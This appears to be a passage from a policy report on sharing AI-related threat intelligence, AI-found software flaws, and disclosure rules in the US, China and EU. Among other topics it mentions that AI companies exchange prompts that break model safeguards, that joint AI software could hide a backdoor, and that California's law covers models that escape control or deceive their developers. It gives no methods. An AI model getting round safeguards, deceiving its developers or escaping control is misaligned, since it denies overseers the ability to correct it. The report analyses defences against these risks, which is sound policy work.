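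| Evaluation results | Tests showing what the model can do to a network like this | Until a stronger model appears, often months |
| Attackers' methods | Entering through remote access, then stealing administrators' passwords | Months to years |
| Strategic warnings | A judgement that the group is preparing to attack power grids | Months to years |

Indicators go out of date fastest because attackers can replace them easily. They can rent another server in minutes, and changing a single character in a malicious file gives it a new fingerprint. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in 2013 with his "pyramid of pain", which ranks information by how much trouble attackers have when defenders act on it. File fingerprints are at the bottom and attackers' habitual methods are at the top.

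Delay matters more for information about attackers' addresses than for information about their methods. If half the addresses went out of use every two days, 47% would still be in use when the German utility finished its search, and 19% when the small country's utility finished. If information about methods lost half its value every six months, it would have lost less than 2% in either case. AI may widen this difference between identifying details and methods, because a model can write a new version of a malicious program for each target.

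The information that stays useful longer is harder to use. A firewall can block an address automatically, but somebody has to read a description of a method and work out what it would look like on the utility's network. Prompt patterns are little use to a utility, but they could help another AI company recognise the same people when they open new accounts there. Evaluation results help governments decide which attacks to prepare for, though reassuring results can go out of date quickly, as Claude Mythos Preview's failure on AISI's industrial range did.

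### Channels between AI companies

The group in the invented case might move to another company's model after losing its accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the most developed arrangement for warnings between AI companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier models.

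The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information: flaws in models, including ways to bypass their safeguards; threats to the models themselves; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

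The agreement clearly covers the trick the attackers used to get the model's help. It is less clear whether the company could also share the six accounts' details, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, and the targets here are power utilities.

There is little public evidence on how well the arrangement works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the arrangement was implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* has since reported that members exchanged security flaws and collections of prompts that break safeguards, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer, but it gave no figures. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and, as needed, to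 set up further channels with governments. For now, attackers can switch to a company outside the agreement, such as DeepSeek, whose model the Artex espionage group used.

A proposed US centre might bring in the government. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) devoted to AI security. Organisations in one sector, such as banking or health, use an ISAC to exchange warnings. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that the project was still an "ongoing policy dialogue", with no completion date. There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened.

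Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the planned centre would serve infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop frontier models. In the invented case, this would exclude the only organisation that saw the attack coming. They want a centre that includes AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers and alerts about current operations, and the companies would supply incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. They also say that existing antitrust protection may not cover sharing information about attacks specific to AI, such as planting harmful examples in a model's training data. They propose that the Department of Homeland Security create a safe harbour for sharing this information, though lasting protection from antitrust suits would probably need an act of Congress.

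The US government has moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about flaws that advanced AI has found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group's announced purpose covers only these flaws, not information about who is attacking whom.

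### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Sharing is a continuing exchange in which everybody gives and receives information. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law usually requires it. Response means containing an incident and recovering from it. In the invented case, the company is sharing when it tells other AI companies about the trick, the German utility is reporting when it notifies its authorities, and closing accounts and blocking addresses are part of the response.

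According to the Forum, companies will limit what they tell a sharing group if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that broad reporting rules can make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. These arguments are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and examines, among other choices, whether a regulator or some other agency should run the system. American aviation has both kinds of system. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, while pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI company might also report a suspicious pattern sooner if the body receiving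 the report could not fine it.

Existing duties to report AI incidents would do little for the utilities in the invented case. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident mostly covers stolen models, models that escape control or deceive their developers, and harm that has already happened, so an attempted break-in at a foreign power company might not count.

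The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the harm and the AI system involved, so that reports from different countries are easier to compare. The framework is voluntary, and it is better suited to learning from past incidents than to stopping one in progress. It could still save time in an emergency if governments agreed in advance what each criterion meant. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest it as one basis for a standard form for the US and Chinese governments.

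### Legal protection in the United States

The first step in the invented case relied on the 2015 Act, which Congress has repeatedly extended for short periods. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

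Few in Congress seem to oppose the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act does not protect new exchanges, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The Act also has no provisions specific to AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI but would benefit from an update. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

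The administration has tried other routes. A White House task force discussed in November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Geller's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026) reports that on 7 December the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage voluntary sharing. Regulators can promise not to punish a company that comes forward, but they cannot stop its customers from suing. The Department of Homeland Security has also set up a new council for talks with infrastructure companies, but the council's founding notice omits the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal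 Shield Industry Wants*.

The rules for compulsory reporting are unfinished too. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. Bureaucracy Times reports that the rule has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

### Does sharing threat information help?

CISA's automated service has the most detailed public record, and its results are discouraging. The Record reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general partly blamed the loss of participants on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contributed data. An earlier review by the same office (DHS OIG, 2022) found that participation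 had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that the quality of the information had improved little. Organisations may have left because the feed was not very useful to them.

The volume later recovered, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but most of the increase came from one private company. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. Old indicators can do harm, because an address that an attacker gave up last month may now belong to an innocent business. If 0.1% of 10 million indicators were wrong, participants who automatically blocked everything on the list would block 10,000 legitimate addresses or files.

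These figures fit the theory of free riding, since most of the service's indicators come from government agencies and relatively few participants contribute their own. But they don't prove it, because a company that contributes nothing to CISA may be active in a private group where it knows the other members. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute in order to limit free riding. Free riding is probably worst in an open government feed, so the feed's problems are weaker evidence about small groups.

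The 2015 Act's two lapses offer another test of how much sharing depends on it. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies might share less, and that the market for cybersecurity services might even collapse. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His account counts against the direst predictions. But the lapses lasted six weeks and a few days, and companies had reason to expect Congress to restore the law. An indefinite lapse could have a larger effect, particularly on AI companies that are not yet used to sharing.

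None of these figures measure how many attacks the warnings prevented, which is hard to know because a utility that blocks an address in time may never find out whether attackers would have used it. Better evidence would come from asking recipients whether a warning arrived before the attackers did and whether it led them to find an intruder or repair a flaw. MISP already lets users record that they have seen a particular indicator on their own network, so some of the tools for collecting such answers exist.

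## Who should be told first when AI finds a dangerous software flaw?

When an AI model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, there may be time to prevent an attack, depending on who hears about the flaw first. The software's maker could fix it, an intelligence service could keep it secret and use it for spying, and a careless or dishonest employee of either could leak it. Anyone who knows of a flaw before a patch exists can protect their own systems or break into other people's.

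### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual terms: the finder publishes the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker issues one sooner. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The wait after the patch gives customers time to install it, which they need to do because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

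*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which telling the software's maker first works. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it, and customers must install the patch faster than attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet, since a model that finds a flaw for one person can find it for another.

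### Rules in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

In the United States, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that the government itself finds or acquires. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, agencies submit flaws that aren't yet public to a board with members from ten departments and agencies. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or military operations. It then either tells the maker or keeps the flaw secret, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, says that the process generally favours disclosure. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the individual decisions are secret and the rules make exceptions for flaws obtained under agreements with contractors or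 foreign governments.

The best-known failure of secrecy predates these rules. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the agency's exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, two months after the patch, an attack called WannaCry used the exploit to lock unpatched computers in about 150 countries, including those of many British hospitals.

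China's rules give the state a much earlier role. Since September 2021, suppliers of network products have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. According to the law firm Garrigues, they must also verify the flaw, immediately tell the supplier of any faulty component, fix the flaw and inform users. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that the rules also forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available or to share them with any foreign organisation except the maker.

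Several Western bodies believe that Chinese spies use these reports. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* describes Atlantic Council research with a similar conclusion. These are the judgements of China's rivals, but the law plainly gives the state the opportunity to use the reports this way.

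The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products only once attackers are actively exploiting it, a rule that has applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to the national CERT where the company has its main establishment and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That CERT passes them to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale, though it may delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds.

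### One flaw under all three sets of rules

Suppose a European company with a Chinese subsidiary makes a remote-access program that utilities use in Europe, the United States and China. On day 0, an AI company's model finds a serious flaw in the program. The AI company tells the maker, which informs its Chinese engineers the same day. An American intelligence agency had found the flaw a year earlier, and the board had let the agency keep it secret. On day 30, the maker learns that criminals are using the flaw. It issues a patch nine days later, the median time for flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, according to research that Mosk cites.

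| Day | Event | Governments newly informed |
|---|---|---|
| −365 | US agency finds the flaw and keeps it | United States |
| 0 | AI company tells the maker | None |
| 2 | Subsidiary reports to the Chinese ministry | China |
| 30 | Maker learns of attacks | None |
| 31 | Early warning under EU rules | EU member states |
| 33 | Full EU notification | None |
| 39 | Maker issues the patch | All that read the notice |
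| 53 | Final EU report due | None |
| 84 | AI company publishes the details | None |

China's ministry learns of the flaw 37 days before the patch, and EU governments learn of it 8 days before. Without an attack, the EU rules would have required no report, but the Chinese deadline would have been the same. The American agency has known about the flaw longest, but it found the flaw itself rather than hearing about it from the AI company. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process doesn't require private companies to report anything, so the US government might otherwise have learned of the flaw from the patch.

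A government that learns of a flaw before it is patched can protect its own utilities, for instance by switching off the vulnerable program. It can also use the flaw to break into another country's utilities, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. More than 50 security specialists raised this objection to the EU's draft rules in 2023, warning that spies and criminals would want access to a collection of unpatched flaws. The EU's final rules limit the danger by requiring reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already has. The Chinese ministry also receives reports of flaws that no attacker has found.

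In late November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component inside a vast number of programs, and told its volunteer maintainers, who released a fix about two weeks later. If Alibaba had obeyed the two-day rule, the ministry would have known about the flaw for most of that time. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw directly and promptly. Other Chinese companies will have noticed the penalty.

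### Project Glasswing

These rules date from when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and did not release the model to the general public.

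By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It also did not release the underlying data, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* points out, so outsiders have to take the total largely on trust.

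More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the code's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for flaws of every severity on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
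|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched reports tripled even though the share patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three. Recent reports account for only part of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, or about 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may be false alarms, flaws the maintainers don't consider worth fixing, or flaws they fixed without telling anyone. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 model findings they checked, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the backlog.

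### Did Glasswing improve defence?

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, published the most careful study of the project in November 2026. He compared disclosures by the 13 known Glasswing firms with those by 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Anthropic's terms bar the Chinese firms from using its models. His method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. It assumes that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

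Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws a month per firm on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which suggests that the model found new flaws. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the Glasswing firms had access, and no effect when he repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier.

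The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison, the increase was about 40%. This comparison covers only the first two months because it had to stop in May, before the project expanded. But it avoids the problem that Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. Anthropic also chose large, capable firms, so a small manufacturer might gain much less from the same model.

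The results for attacks are weaker. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4%. However, the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month for all the firms together. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't exploiting. Mosk's summary says that AI helped defenders fix flaws before attackers exploited them, but the study acknowledges that this has not yet led to a measurable drop in attacks. The results rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall. Many of the exploits in use that summer probably predated the launch, so a benefit could appear later.

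### Known but unfixed

Mosk found that Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. This seems to contradict the open-source figures, probably because Microsoft can assign more engineers, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic reports that some maintainers asked it to send flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. However, Mosk counts only flaws that firms have disclosed. His estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas the wider group of 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks. Large firms may therefore have an undisclosed backlog too.

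A patch then has to reach the machines that need it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon figures showing that, in 2025, organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to repair one rose from 32 days to 43. Security teams dealt with each flaw they reached about as fast as before, but the number of cases had grown by 78% and they reached a smaller share.

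Sistany argues that unrepaired flaws are more dangerous than average, because teams tend to do cheap repairs first and the expensive ones often involve a product's basic design, where a flaw can help an attacker most. This is plausible, though Sistany offers no measurements and concedes that some very dangerous flaws are cheap to fix. A company's list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target, because anyone who steals it doesn't need to search for flaws.

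The backlog makes it hard to set deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual wait before public disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with a target of seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Speed matters because criminals may find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck found cases where a patch appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw, which may mean that somebody else had found it first. But if maintainers can't work faster, shorter deadlines will make more flaws public before they are patched. Anthropic offers 14-day extensions to maintainers who are making progress and promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. The risk will depend largely on how generously it applies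 these exceptions.

### Giving defenders a head start

An AI company can also help defenders by giving them a new AI model before anyone else. Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. The company first decides how many weeks to keep its AI model from attackers, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once that is released, and write an exploit.

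Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. The study's success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview, imply these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch released |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
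| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better AI model at the same time, both work faster and the attacker still wins. The defender finishes first on average only with a head start. Even then, the benefit is modest because users need about nine more weeks to install the patch everywhere. The modelled frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The best head start was 24 weeks.

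That figure shouldn't guide policy. It applies to a race over two flaws, and with one flaw the best head start was only 12 weeks. It also depends on an assumed cost of delay, which the researchers chose from the range where the company faces a real choice. The success rates came from a language model playing five different security experts. The finding that some head start beats immediate release is more robust. It held in 95% of runs for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview when the researchers varied the success rates within their margins of uncertainty.

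The mathematical model also assumes that attackers can't get a comparable AI model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable AI models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A company that holds back its model can therefore give defenders time only until a competitor releases a comparable one, unless competitors agree to wait as well.

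A head start also leaves the company to decide whose software gets protected. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, but Chinese and Russian firms remained excluded. People in many countries use Chinese routers and cameras, so some of the flaws left unfound threaten people outside China. An unplanned shift in independent researchers' work partly made up for this. Mosk found that researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Their reports on Chinese products seem to have risen too, though that estimate rests on few people.

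### An international patching queue

If there are more flaws than people can fix, governments could agree on which to fix first. An international patching queue would rank flaws by how many people depend on the software and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. A flaw in the controls of a water pump would then come before one in a photo editor.

Fixing the most dangerous flaws first could make a large difference. Maintainers fixed about 15% as many open-source flaws between May and November as Anthropic reported. At that rate, choosing flaws at random would fix about 15% of the most dangerous tenth, while starting with that tenth could in principle fix all of it with the same effort. In practice, a volunteer who knows one encryption library can't easily repair another, and Anthropic's reports went to 680 separate projects. A queue would therefore need both an agreed order and money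 to pay engineers to work on the projects with serious flaws.

The greater danger is that the queue would be a list of the world's worst unpatched flaws, which any member government could use for attacks and thieves would want to steal. One way to reduce this risk is to leave the details with the software's maker. Anthropic's public ledger already does something similar by publishing a hash for each finding. A hash is a short code calculated from the details that doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed. A queue could add a severity rating and a rough count of users, which is enough information to decide where to send money but not to write an exploit.

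China's participation would still be difficult. Its rules bar companies from giving details of flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker, and the companies would still have to report each flaw to the ministry within two days. A queue among countries that already trust one another is more realistic. It could build on the CVE programme, which the US government helps to run and which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a common reference number. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that officials want AI companies to play a larger role in the programme.

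### A shared duty to disclose

States could go further and promise to tell software makers about the flaws they find. In 2015, UN members endorsed a weak version of this promise, a voluntary norm that encourages responsible reporting of flaws.

The obvious objection to a general duty to disclose is that intelligence services won't give up their stock of zero-days. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes these flaws as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. A government that disclosed all of its zero-days would immediately lose access to foreign networks, and it couldn't check whether its rival had done the same. Outsiders usually learn that a service kept a flaw only when the flaw leaks or a victim catches the service using it. A general duty would therefore constrain mainly the governments that intended to comply.

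AI could make a service's stock of zero-days less valuable. In 2017, RAND Corporation researchers estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a typical stock each year. At that rate, about three quarters of the stock would still be secret after five years, compared with only 3% if AI raised the rate to 50%. A service would then give up less by disclosing a flaw, since it would probably lose the flaw soon anyway. But services can use the same AI to find replacements, and they have reason to attack sooner if a flaw won't stay secret for long. Attackers show no sign yet of running out of zero-days. Mosk found that the number exploited in Glasswing firms' products, about four a month, did not change after the launch.

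Governments are more likely to accept a narrower duty to tell the maker once they see somebody else using a flaw. By then, the flaw is worth less to the intelligence service that kept it secret, because the other attacker may soon expose it. The service's country is also in danger. The EU already requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are using, but does not require this of intelligence services. The narrower promise would be as hard to verify as the broader one, but governments would have less reason to break it.

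## When does sharing information make everyone less safe?

Most information about threats can help attackers as well as defenders. A description of an attack on one country's power grid may help another country protect its own, but it may also reach people who want to copy the attack. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in arms control, where states must decide how much information to reveal to an adversary.

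### Why states rarely agree to limit weapons

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that arms control deals fail because inspectors see too much. Someone checking that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This would explain why rivals don't agree to stop building weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides could gain from a deal. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state with enough inspectors on its rival's territory could catch cheating and wouldn't need to trust its rival.

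Their mathematical model has two states. One could arm itself, and the other watches it and can respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. A deal between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state does better to comply than to cheat. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

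Some invented numbers show how the transparency requirement works. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year, has a 10% chance of succeeding that year, and would leave the state 50 units better off if it did. An attempt is then worth 4 units on average. Suppose also that the deal gives the state benefits worth 10 units, which it loses if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors catch it before then. If monitors catch an unfinished programme with probability τ, the deal deters cheating when:

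*10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 4*

Monitors therefore have to catch at least a third of unfinished programmes. If spies and satellites can do that, the deal needs no inspectors. If they catch only a fifth, the state has to let inspectors in, and whether the deal works depends on what else they learn. If inspections good enough to catch a third of programmes also make an attack attractive, no level of inspection will work, because weaker inspections would not deter cheating and stronger ones would be even more dangerous.

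In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that monitoring can also expose other secrets that the state keeps in the same places as its weapons.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open docks where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks were. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that concealed weapons programmes and protected him. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still had reason to obstruct inspections, because the United States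 was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The 1987 US-Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles is a more encouraging case. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own side couldn't accept them. They later proposed narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

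These cases show that the trade-off can block a deal, but not how often it is the main reason. The arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause that spending. Coe and Vaynman also believe that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off, but this assumes Washington would have settled for disarmament when it was also trying to remove Saddam. Domestic politics also matters. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible.

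AI is a harder case than missiles. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy for spies to tell apart from civilian ships. A model that can break into a network may also be the one a bank uses to write software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma this creates for states, which want to curb costly military competition but keep valuable civilian uses.

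### What rivals risk when they cooperate on AI

A warning differs from an inspection because the sender chooses what to reveal. It still has to contain enough detail for the recipient to believe it and act on it, and that may be more than the sender can safely give a rival. In their study of technical cooperation on AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- Joint research can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some methods that make models safer also make them perform better.
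- It can help a rival catch up, for instance by giving it access to expertise or computing power.
- It can expose secrets outside AI. To estimate what an AI attack could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know those networks in detail.
- It can create openings for sabotage. A partner could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that the two sides develop together.

They applied these risks to four areas of work:

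| Area | A main danger | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about models or data centres | A partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols: shared procedures and definitions | States push rules that favour their own companies | Write down only what all sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | A partner misuses the computers or plants a backdoor | Share general testing software, not national systems |
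| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities help a rival improve its own | Test less sensitive abilities and keep test data private |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two. They base the ranking on argument rather than measurement, and their list of areas is incomplete. They also did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the ranking is only a limited guide to cooperation against misuse. Rivals can safely agree on a definition of an AI incident, but that won't stop an attack in progress. Test results showing that a model can take over a power company's network would help defenders much more, but the same information makes the results sensitive.

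The risk also varies within each area. Testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals little of military value, whereas a rival could use a good hacking test to train its own models to hack better. Hacking tests have probably become more sensitive since the study appeared in 2025, because models can now do much more.

### How many recipients are too many?

Each additional recipient, even a friendly one, is another person or computer that could leak a secret. If each of *n* parties has an independent probability *l* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *l*)ⁿ. When *l* is 2%, this chance is about 10% for 5 parties and 55% for 40.

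A simple test compares this danger with the benefit. Let *d* be the damage that each recipient avoids because of the information, *H* the harm from a leak, and *r* the chance that attackers would have found the secret anyway. Sharing is worthwhile if:

*n × d > [1 − (1 − l)ⁿ] × (1 − r) × H*

The factor (1 − *r*) is needed because a leak does no extra harm if attackers would have learned the secret anyway. Suppose each recipient avoids 1 unit of damage and a leak would cause 100.

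| Recipients | Damage avoided | Expected harm, *r* = 0 | Expected harm, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 55.4 | 27.7 |

If attackers could never find the secret on their own, sharing it would do more harm than good in both groups. If they had a 50% chance of finding it, sharing would be worthwhile in both, though only barely in the group of five.

The larger group needs an *r* of only about 28% to pass the test, compared with 48% for the smaller one. Once a secret has probably leaked, telling one more party adds little danger but still helps that party. With these numbers and *r* at zero, the net loss grows until about 34 parties know and then starts to shrink. Telling a medium-sized group can therefore be worse than telling almost nobody or telling everybody.

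This result depends on every recipient gaining equally, which is often untrue. A software maker can protect all its customers by fixing a flaw, so telling the maker alone may bring most of the benefit. The test also treats *d* as fixed, but *d* tends to rise with *r*, because a warning about a flaw that no attacker will ever find prevents no damage. This makes the case for sharing stronger when rediscovery is likely and weaker when it is unlikely.

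### When AI weakens the case for secrecy

If a secret has to last one year, both groups in the example fail the test at the 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate that RAND estimated in 2017, but they would pass if AI raised the rate to 50%. A government that kept the flaw secret would then leave its own hospitals and utilities exposed to attackers, who would have an even chance of finding it within the year.

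However, models that find flaws faster don't help attackers who can't use them. If only one company's unreleased model can find a flaw, *r* may stay low until other companies or open-weight developers catch up. In hacking, open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind. That may be enough time to repair a web browser but not the controls of every water pump. Keeping a flaw secret for a few months can be worthwhile if defenders can fix it before attackers find it, even if its discovery within ten years is almost certain.

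Attackers will not all find a security flaw at the same time. A foreign intelligence service might rediscover it and use it sparingly for spying. If a government publishes the details because one rival probably has them, it also makes them available to every criminal gang.

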